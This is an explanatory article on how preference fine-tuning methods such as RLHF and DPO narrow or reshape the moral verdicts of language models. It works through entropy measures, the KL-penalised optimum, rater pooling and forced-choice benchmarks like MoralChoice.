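# How preference fine-tuning changes the moral uncertainty language models express

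## Base models, chat models and how a moral verdict distribution is read

A large language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. When asked a moral question, it has some probability of answering yes, some of answering no, and some of doing something else, such as setting out the considerations on both sides. The model therefore has a distribution of possible responses, called its verdict distribution, rather than a single stored answer.

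Developers build an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word of a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything afterwards and produces the chat model that the public uses. Preference fine-tuning, which researchers more often call preference optimisation, is the part of post-training that pushes a model towards answers a judge has rated above others. On contested moral questions, base models often spread their answers over several verdicts, while chat models tend to give one verdict with confidence, or the same balanced summary nearly every time. This change may be a loss of moral uncertainty, which means not being sure which moral view is right, but it is not obvious that the base model's spread was uncertainty or that preference fine-tuning removed it.

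### How a base model becomes a chat model

In pretraining, the penalty at each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 55 of every 100 writers who discuss a certain white lie defend it, the model minimises its penalty by giving a defence a probability of 55 per cent. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, give this as a reason to expect base models to reproduce the mix of opinion among the people who wrote the training text. They expect only an approximate match, and those people are internet writers, not the public at large.

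A base model may already have been trained on assistant-style text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. The developers trained the base model on about 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, then on another 100 billion tokens that included instruction-and-answer examples and worked reasoning. If that text narrows the model's moral verdicts, a comparison that starts from this base model will miss the effect.

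Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers take example prompts paired with the answers the model should give and train the model to raise the probability of those answers (Bhatia, Nayak et al., *Value Drifts*, 2025). The objective is the same as in pretraining and only the text differs, so the model still learns to match the frequencies in its training text, which now depend on who wrote the examples. For Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, two other language models wrote the answers to about 2.3 million prompts.

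Preference optimisation follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, contrasts this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model to the pairs without a separate reward model. The preferences do not always come from people. For most of Olmo 3 Think's pairs, no person ranked the answers, and the developers simply labelled the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as preferred and the answer from a model with 0.6 billion as rejected.

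Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs code and scores the result. Olmo 3 uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each sampled answer against others for the same prompt. This stage may also affect moral opinions, because Olmo 3's mix includes general chat prompts, some from a collection that contains political debates. Another language model grades the answers to these chat prompts. The order of stages varies between models, and according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning entirely.

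### Why most comparisons cannot name the stage

Most published studies compare a released base model with the released chat model, so any difference they find is the combined effect of everything done to the model in between. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has eight post-training stages. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), commercial developers rarely run the pipeline only once, and they keep revising preference data, safety policies and reward models. With closed models, an outsider may not even know which model is the base. Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that the OpenAI model they treated as the base of GPT-3.5 was actually its base, and they asked readers to treat that comparison with caution.

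Intermediate checkpoints only partly help isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled seven model families that offer a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint. "Aligned" means DPO in four of them and RLHF or GRPO in the other three. It can also be hard to tell which model a checkpoint was trained from. The InternLM2 model that appears to be the parent of the SFT version has had extra pretraining, and the true parent is a separate release. Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, starts its SFT from the finished SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, so comparing it with the base model measures the effect of two rounds of fine-tuning.

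Developers change the training method and the training data together when they move from one stage to the next, so comparing stages doesn't show which one caused a difference. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point out that earlier work blamed DPO for lost variety in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning, without separating method from data. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its contrasts between public checkpoints observational for this reason. To attribute a change to one training choice, a researcher has to train copies of the same model and alter only that choice.

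### Two ways of reading a verdict distribution

One method is to read the model's probabilities directly. The researcher presents the question with lettered options, records the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token, and rescales these probabilities to sum to one. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) repeats each question under eight orderings of the options, because a model may favour a letter or a position regardless of content. It also requires the letters together to have at least 50 per cent of the probability before rescaling. A base model might give them only 4 per cent and the rest to unrelated continuations, and a ratio computed from that 4 per cent would mean little.

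Researchers can also estimate a verdict distribution by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this because several companies did not expose token probabilities. For each ambiguous dilemma, they drew ten answers to each of six phrasings. Sampling also works on free text if the responses are labelled. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a language model to sort each response into yes, no, both or other. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) combines the two methods, using first-token probabilities where they are available and the frequencies of 20 samples for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

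Counting sampled answers introduces its own errors. If a model answers yes 97 per cent of the time, ten draws will all come out yes about 74 per cent of the time (0.97 to the tenth power), and the researcher will record no spread. Lowering the sampling "temperature" below 1 also increases the most likely word's lead. At 0.7, which Bhatia and colleagues use, a one-word answer with an 80/20 split comes out at about 88/12. Karouzos and colleagues sample at 0.6 and keep only the most likely words that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, so a one-word verdict with a 3 per cent chance would never appear. These settings are defensible for comparing models with each other but poor for estimating how much minority opinion a model retains.

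Base and chat models do not always get the same prompt. Base models have no chat format, so Bhatia and colleagues append "Response:" to the question for base models only. Part of a measured gap between the two models may come from such differences in prompts.

### The white lie in numbers

Take the question "Should I tell a white lie?", which Scherrer and colleagues offer as an example of moral ambiguity. The usual measure of how far a model spreads its verdicts is entropy:

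$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and entropy is measured in bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely, reaching 1 bit for two options and about 1.58 bits for three. Some papers divide by this maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1.

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, so a model at 97 per cent yes and a model at 97 per cent no get the same score. Comparing two distributions answer by answer needs another quantity, and much of the literature uses the Jensen-Shannon distance:

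$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_i + q_i)$$

The recipe is to average the two distributions, measure how far each lies from the average, and take the square root of the mean. Identical distributions are at distance 0, and distributions with no answer in common are at distance 1. (With natural logarithms the maximum is about 0.83, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

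The table covers three invented models and an invented population in which 60 per cent of people say yes and 40 per cent say no.

| Model | Yes | No | Balanced summary | Entropy (bits) | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Chat model, decisive | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Chat model, always balanced | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

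Both chat models have narrowed, but in different ways. The decisive model concentrates on one verdict. The balanced model hedges uniformly, giving the same non-committal answer every time, so its entropy is zero even though every response mentions more than one view. Training can push the same base model in either direction. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 0.38. When they used Alpaca, a synthetic instruction set, the neutral share barely changed and the share of supportive answers rose by 0.15.

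A model that always hedges is easy to score wrongly. If the researcher counts only yes and no, it has given no valid answers. Scherrer and colleagues assigned such cases a likelihood of 0.5, which gives a full bit of entropy, the maximum uncertainty. They needed this rule less often because they also instructed reluctant models to answer. If hedging were counted as a third answer, the same model would have zero entropy and appear completely certain.

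It matters that researchers compute entropy separately for each question, because pooling the answers first would make a model that is sure of yes on half the questions and sure of no on the rest look completely undecided. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that most models are decisive on each scenario, with probabilities concentrated near the two ends of the scale.

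### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether either form of narrowing is a loss depends on what one wanted from the spread of verdicts. Sorensen and colleagues give three definitions of pluralism that much later work has adopted.

A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. The base model in the table comes close. Applying the definition requires choosing a population, and it is hard to say whose views a general-purpose assistant should match. A model that meets the definition also expresses common but harmful opinions as often as the population does.

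Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if a single response presents every reasonable answer to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would accept it. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of ideas the public regards as acceptable. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding badly produces false balance.

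Steerable pluralism, or steerability, is a model's ability to faithfully adopt a perspective that the prompt asks for, such as that of a strict Kantian who condemns every lie.

The always-balanced chat model has completely lost distributional pluralism, since nobody in the imagined population answers with a summary. But if its summary fairly presents the cases for and against the white lie, it has gained Overton pluralism, which the base model's one-word answers lacked. A bare "it depends" would not be enough. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the suggestion that ordinary chat training suits Overton pluralism, because long conversational answers tend to include several perspectives. The decisive model has lost distributional pluralism without gaining Overton pluralism. Either chat model might still be steerable, which needs a separate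 test. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, reports that current instruction tuning damages steerability as well as the match to human distributions.

### What a spread can be

A 55/45 split can come about for at least three reasons, and the entropy is 0.99 bits in every case.

It may be noise. Imagine a model that always picks whichever option comes first on the page. Over both orderings it splits 50/50 and scores a full bit, with no view about lying whatever. Scherrer and colleagues separate this from real indecision by splitting the entropy of the averaged answers into two parts:

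$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_z H(p_z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_z \sum_i p_{z,i}\log_2\frac{p_{z,i}}{\bar p_i}$$

Here $p_z$ is the model's distribution under wording $z$, $n$ is the number of wordings and $\bar p$ is the average distribution. The first term is the spread within a fixed wording, and the second is the disagreement between wordings. For the model that always picks the first option, the first term is zero and the second is one bit. Real models can behave similarly. Several small OpenAI models looked uncertain even on easy dilemmas, and Scherrer and colleagues traced much of this to option order and question template.

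Run-to-run variation on a fixed wording is less likely to be pure accident. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly tested four chat models on 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts. DeepSeek V3 gave identical verdicts across runs on 86.6 per cent of them, and another model did so on 96.1 per cent. Changes to the text flipped the verdict more often in scenarios with more run-to-run variation. The paper interprets these scenarios as ambiguous cases, open to several plausible judgments. That is reasonable, though a model that is nearly evenly split between verdicts will switch easily, whatever caused the split.

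Entropy can also fall on questions that have nothing to do with morals, without the model having resolved any doubt. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) had models choose a number from 30 possibilities. In one pair, the base model's most likely choice was 17, with probability 0.178, while the instruction-tuned version chose 15 with probability 0.993.

The spread that remains after accounting for noise may reflect human disagreement. A base model predicts what some writer would say next, so the 55/45 split may be its forecast of which kind of writer produced the text, with each kind holding a firm opinion. Similarly, a pollster can be certain that white lies are wrong and still forecast that 55 per cent of people will approve of them. The spread may instead be the model's own doubt, in the limited sense that the considerations it represents don't settle the verdict.

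A spread between yes and no answers may reflect uncertainty about who is writing or doubt about the moral question. These are hard to tell apart from the probabilities alone, but changing the context can help. If the question is whether a lie is acceptable, and the spread comes from not knowing who is writing, then placing the opening of a sermon on honesty before the question should remove most of the yes answers. A spread that survived every such clue about the author would be better evidence of doubt.

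## Why optimising for preferred answers can narrow a model's verdicts

In pretraining, a model's loss rises if it assigns too much probability to one verdict on white lies. Preference optimisation instead scores each answer, so a model can raise its average score by giving the best-scoring answer more often. How far this narrows its verdicts depends mainly on how much better one answer scores than another and on how close the developers keep the model to its starting point.

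### Matching frequencies, or matching one answer

Suppose a share $p_i$ of the texts about a certain white lie reach verdict $i$, and the model gives that verdict probability $q_i$. The model's average loss (the cross-entropy) splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The model's average loss on the texts has two parts. The first is the entropy of the texts, which the model cannot change. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the texts and the model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the texts are split 55/45 between two verdicts, a model that assigns the same probabilities has an average loss of 0.69. A model that gives the majority verdict 97 per cent has an average loss of 1.60, because its loss is 3.5 on each text with the minority verdict.

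Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but usually shows the model one answer per prompt. The share $p_i$ is then 1 for that answer, and the loss falls to zero as the model's probability for it rises to 1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes this point for a model flexible enough to represent any distribution. The loss works the same way whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or for a verdict on white lies.

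In practice, models also generalise between similar prompts. If some examples defend small lies and others condemn them, a model may still give each verdict some of the time on a question it has not seen. That is less likely when all the examples come from one or two sources, as they did for Olmo 3 Think.

### The optimum of reward training with a penalty

Preference optimisation starts from a reward $r(y)$, a single number for each answer $y$. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51 per cent of raters and the other by 49 per cent. The first earns a slightly higher reward, so if developers maximised only the average reward, the best policy would be to give it every time.

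To prevent this, and to stop the model exploiting flaws in the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$ (usually the SFT model, though the arithmetic is the same for a base model). The new model $\pi$ then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is again a KL divergence, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. To find the maximum, define a candidate distribution

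$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln \pi^*(y) - \ln \pi_0(y) + \ln Z\right]$. If we put this into $J$, the terms in $\ln \pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the remaining sum is a KL divergence, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$. For two answers A and B, it is easier to work with odds:

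$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\; e^{\beta\,(r_A - r_B)}$$

Papers define $\beta$ differently, so a small $\beta$ can mean a strong penalty in one paper and a weak one in another. Dierking and colleagues use it as above, as does *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026). Xiao and colleagues, like most papers on DPO, use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ in the formula above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls that weight $\tau$.

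### From a slim majority to a near-certain verdict

The formula needs a reward, and developers usually get one by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to raters' choices. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

Inverting this formula gives a reward gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ when a share $p$ of raters prefers verdict A. If 55 per cent prefer A, the gap is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20.

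If a base model splits 50/50 between the verdicts, training with $\beta = 1$ gives odds of $e^{0.20} = 1.22$ in favour of A, so A gets 55 per cent, the same share as among the raters. With $\beta = 5$ the odds are 2.73 and A gets 73 per cent. With $\beta = 20$ the odds are 55 to 1, A gets 98 per cent, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.13, although 45 per cent of raters preferred the other verdict. The table repeats the calculation for other majorities.

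| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that penalty weights typically lie between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a $\beta$ between 10 and 100. They write the optimum as the base probability times the raters' share raised to the power $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999 per cent for the majority. Dierking and colleagues make the same point about small reward gaps. Researchers have since measured the amplification by training models on mixtures of opinions that they chose.

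Repeating the training compounds the effect. Suppose developers train a model with $\beta = 5$, then train the resulting model again on the same reward. The second round multiplies the odds by the same factor, so two rounds equal one round with $\beta = 10$. The 55 per cent majority rises from 73 per cent after one round to 98 per cent after four, even though the penalty in each round looked fairly strong. Commercial developers also revise the reward data between rounds, so this exact compounding is a simplification.

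Under the formula, training can also widen the spread of verdicts. If the base model gives A only 10 per cent and 55 per cent of raters prefer A, training with $\beta = 5$ raises A to 23 per cent, which increases the entropy. With $\beta = 20$, training raises A past 50 per cent to 86 per cent. Whether a given amount of training narrows or widens the verdicts therefore depends partly on the base model's initial probabilities.

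### Uniform hedging from the same formula

The same arithmetic can produce a model that hedges nearly every time. Suppose the base model answers yes 45 per cent of the time, no 45 per cent, and with a balanced summary 10 per cent. Suppose also that the summary earns a reward 1 higher than either verdict, which under Bradley-Terry means about 73 per cent of raters prefer it to a bare yes or a bare no. With $\beta = 5$, the weight on the summary becomes $0.10 \times e^5 = 14.8$, while yes and no keep 0.45 each. After rescaling, the model gives the summary about 94 per cent of the time and each verdict just under 3 per cent. The entropy of its answers drops from 1.37 bits to 0.37.

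Training has not changed the balance between yes and no. If the formula held exactly, a forced choice between the two verdicts would still split 50/50, as in the base model, even though nearly all of the model's free-text answers would be the same summary.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Raters hold different moral views, but a standard reward model is not given information about who made which judgement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's choices together ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of voters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs.

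Borda count tends to favour compromises, including hedged answers. Suppose that, of 100 raters, 40 think the white lie is acceptable and 40 think it is wrong. These 80 raters rank their own verdict first, a balanced summary second and the opposite verdict last. The other 20 rank the summary first and split evenly between the two verdicts. The summary then beats each verdict by 60 to 40, because raters who hold the opposite verdict also prefer the summary. Its reward is higher than either verdict's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. If the base model gives each verdict 45 per cent and the summary 10 per cent, the summary's share rises to 46 per cent at $\beta = 5$ and 99.7 per cent at $\beta = 20$, although only a fifth of the raters ranked it first.

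Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 to each low-income student and −1 to each high-income student, and four in five users are high-income, its average value is 1.2. Yet it loses 80 per cent of comparisons and ends up with a reward 1.39 below the alternative. Likewise, on moral questions, someone who finds an act monstrous counts for no more than someone who mildly approves of it.

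This isn't obviously bad, since Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But developers can't avoid it by fitting the comparisons better, because they also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. When the disagreement is random error with the same distribution for every answer, the ranking generally agrees with average benefit.

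The researchers also found signs of hidden context in real data. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, then calculated what share of the variation in scores the answer itself accounted for. The share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two.

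Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, study how pooling preference data affects minority groups. The single reward model that best fits the pooled data reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive, and shrinks as the KL penalty becomes heavier. In an experiment with raters simulated by GPT-4, they varied the ratio between two groups with different preferences. At 1:1, the reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. At 10:1, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

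One remedy is to fit a separate reward model to each group and train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained this way beat the untrained model in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A language model trained with a single reward model on the 10:1 mixture won 55 and 45 per cent, respectively.

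This protects minorities, but it does not necessarily keep a spread of verdicts. Suppose each of two groups gives its own verdict a reward of 1, the opposite verdict 0 and a balanced summary 0.6. A 50/50 mix of verdicts gives each group an average reward of 0.5, so always giving the summary is better for the worst-off group. If the groups gave the summary only 0.4, the 50/50 mix would be better. On moral questions, the method could therefore easily produce uniform hedging.

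### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" to describe a model that virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute this partly to the starting model. Even with $\beta = 1$, the odds after training are the starting odds times the raters' odds, so the trained model matches its raters only if the starting model gave both answers equal probability. If the starting model gives answer A 99 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of raters prefer B, the odds for A after training are $99 \times 0.25$, or about 25 to 1. The trained model still gives A 96 per cent of the time. If the starting model assigns an answer zero probability, no finite reward can raise that probability above zero.

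To see how often starting models are this lopsided, they drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two openly available models, and compared the probabilities within each pair. In very many pairs, one response had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. This is limited evidence about moral verdicts, because the probability of a whole response is a product over all its words, so a long response is far less probable than a short one even if both reach the same verdict. For example, the probabilities of two defences of the same white lie could easily differ by 99 to 1. They also suggest response length as a possible cause.

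To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues look for a replacement for the KL penalty that makes the trained model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly. They derive a differential equation that any such term must satisfy and find that, apart from parts that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is $-\ln \pi(y)$. Averaged over answers, this is the entropy of the model's own distribution. The objective and its optimum become

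$$\max_\pi \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\right] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

This is the earlier formula with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that assigns every answer the same probability. If raters split 55/45 between two answers, the tuned model produces those answers in the same 55/45 ratio.

The pure version failed on real text because meaningless strings of words vastly outnumber sensible answers, and the reward model doesn't reliably give them low scores. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text is, where lower usually means more natural writing) rose to 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This reduced the gap between the language model's preferences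 and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

A closer match did not bring more variety, however. In the same Llama experiment, the entropy of the responses fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and their average length more than doubled. Besides, the method matches the reward model, so it inherits whatever pooling has already done to the raters' views. (Dierking and colleagues avoid this by letting the developer specify the mix of stances directly, in a method they call stance-distribution matching.)

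Matching the split in raters' preferences can also reproduce their errors. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this is probably random error. If all of it were, each rater would be picking the worse answer about a quarter of the time, and a model that matched them would give the worse answer equally often. Amplifying the majority would then cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote does. Xiao and colleagues similarly ask for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. But anonymous pooled comparisons don't show whether a 75/25 split comes from carelessness or conviction.

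### Whether the penalty causes collapse or slows it

Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both attribute the loss of minority views to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising expected reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting the loss.

The second account seems more accurate. Without any penalty, a model trained on a 51/49 preference gives the majority answer every time, and every finite $\beta$ gives something less extreme. The first account makes sense if we compare the model with one that mirrors its raters. By that standard, the usual penalty is too weak, and it pulls towards the starting model's opinions when it should pull towards the raters'.

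The form of the penalty matters as well as its weight. The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL divergence, which averages over the answers the trained model gives. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains that this divergence penalises a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the starting model, but not for dropping answers that the starting model would have given. If the starting model is split 50/50 between verdicts A and B, the penalty for dropping B entirely is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, before weighting. At $\beta = 20$ that is 0.035 in units of reward, while the move to A gains half the reward gap, or 0.10. At $\beta = 5$ the penalty is 0.14, which is more than the gain.

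The "forward" KL divergence averages over the starting model's answers, and it becomes infinite if tuning rules out any of them entirely. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) tested several divergences inside DPO and found that the reverse form gave the lowest entropy and the forward form the highest. But Xiao and colleagues show that changing the divergence within this family doesn't remove the pull towards the starting model's own preferences.

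The penalised optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the starting model might give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The result is mathematically correct, but a minority verdict can still become too rare to matter in practice. With a 55 per cent majority and $\beta = 100$, its probability is about one in 500 million.

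### How DPO departs from the formula

DPO starts from the same objective. Rearranged, the optimum expresses the reward as the (weighted) logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the starting model did. DPO puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry model in place of a learned reward. Write $w$ for the penalty weight, so $w = 1/\beta$, and $\Delta$ for the change in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss on each pair is then

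$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\Delta}}$$

If 55 per cent of the raters who see a pair prefer A, the average loss is lowest at $\Delta = 0.20/w$, the same value that reward training gives. But preference datasets often hold only one judgement per pair. Each pair then looks unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows without limit, however divided raters would have been. Most of Olmo 3 Think's pairs have only one judgement, and no person ranked them.

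A separate reward model reduces the problem, because it has to fit many prompts at once and gives similar answers similar scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats a warning that a model trained with DPO, which lacks this restraint, may end up giving the same answer every time. The paper describes an alternative, identity policy optimisation (IPO), whose loss is the squared distance between $\Delta$ and a fixed target, so pushing the odds past the target increases the loss.

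In real training runs the model stops well short of infinity, and the penalty weight $w$ doesn't determine the stopping point in a simple way. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that $w$ also multiplies the size of every training update. At the start of training the update is proportional to $w/2$, so the model learns very slowly when the penalty is very light.

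Kruzhilov trained a small Qwen chat model with different penalty weights at a fixed learning rate. The model moved furthest from its starting point at a weight of 0.002, where the KL divergence was 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01. Below about 0.001 it hardly moved. The weights that Slocum and colleagues call typical are above 0.002, and in that range a lighter penalty did move the model further, as the formula implies. The most common optimisers also hide part of the effect. Still, two DPO runs with the same stated penalty but different learning rates can narrow a model by quite different amounts. The loss curve is also a poor guide to how far a model has moved, since Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

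### When the base model's spread survives

If two verdicts earn the same reward, $e^{\beta r}$ is the same for both, so the odds between them stay the same as in the base model, however weak the penalty. If the penalty is strong, even a clear preference among the raters has little effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, a 55 per cent majority moves a model split 50/50 between two verdicts to 50.5 per cent for the majority's choice. The model collapses onto one verdict only if the rewards differ consistently and the optimisation is strong enough to amplify the difference.

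Equal rewards might be fairly common on moral questions, for a reason that a two-answer example hides. A model can reach the same verdict $v$ in many different wordings, and the formula applies to each wording separately. Adding them up gives

$$P^*(v) \;\propto\; P_0(v) \times \text{average of } e^{\beta r(y)} \text{ over the base model's answers that reach } v$$

Suppose raters care only about clear writing, and the base model's defences of white lies are as clearly written as its condemnations. The averages for the two verdicts are then equal and the split stays at 55/45, although training may have cut thousands of wordings down to a few. A loss of variety in wording is therefore not evidence of a loss of variety in verdicts. Conversely, if the reward model scores long, cautious answers higher for reasons of style, the verdicts will shift towards hedging even if no rater has expressed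 a view about lying.

The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum, both of which Xiao and colleagues state as working hypotheses. It treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model's answer to a dilemma outside the preference data depends on how it generalises from the prompts in that data.

The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 offers a test of these assumptions because it uses no KL penalty. Taken literally, the formula then has an infinite $\beta$ and predicts a single top-scoring answer to every prompt. Karouzos and colleagues found that versions of the model that went straight from pretraining to this stage kept on average 93 per cent of the variety of meaning in the base model's answers across 15 tasks. Most of those tasks involved work such as summarisation, coding and reasoning, and the reward often came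 from a program checking the answer, so different opinions may have earned similar rewards.

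## Forced-choice moral dilemmas before and after chat training

If preference optimisation narrows the range of a model's moral verdicts, forced-choice tests, which require the model to pick one of two actions, should show the change. Because the model cannot answer with a balanced summary, these tests can detect only a shift towards decisive answers. Researchers have given models hundreds of moral dilemmas in this format but have seldom compared a base model with its chat version.

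### MoralChoice

Much of this work uses MoralChoice, a 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues. It contains 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, and draws on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". In 687 scenarios the right choice is clear, as when a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate. Three annotators checked each one, and the researchers dropped any that a majority found ambiguous. In the other 680, there are moral reasons against both actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous scenarios by hand, had an OpenAI model generate more, and removed duplicates and incoherent ones.

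Each of 28 models received every scenario in six forms, which combined three question templates with both orders of the actions. The first template asks for A or B. The second tells the model to repeat its chosen action exactly, and the third tells it to answer yes or no to "Would you prefer" one action over the other. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) reproduces the second and third templates.

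Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios. The exceptions often involved sport and games. For example, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball to playing fairly. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* speculates that minor cheating is common in pretraining text. If so, models learn partly from what people do, which may differ from what people approve of.

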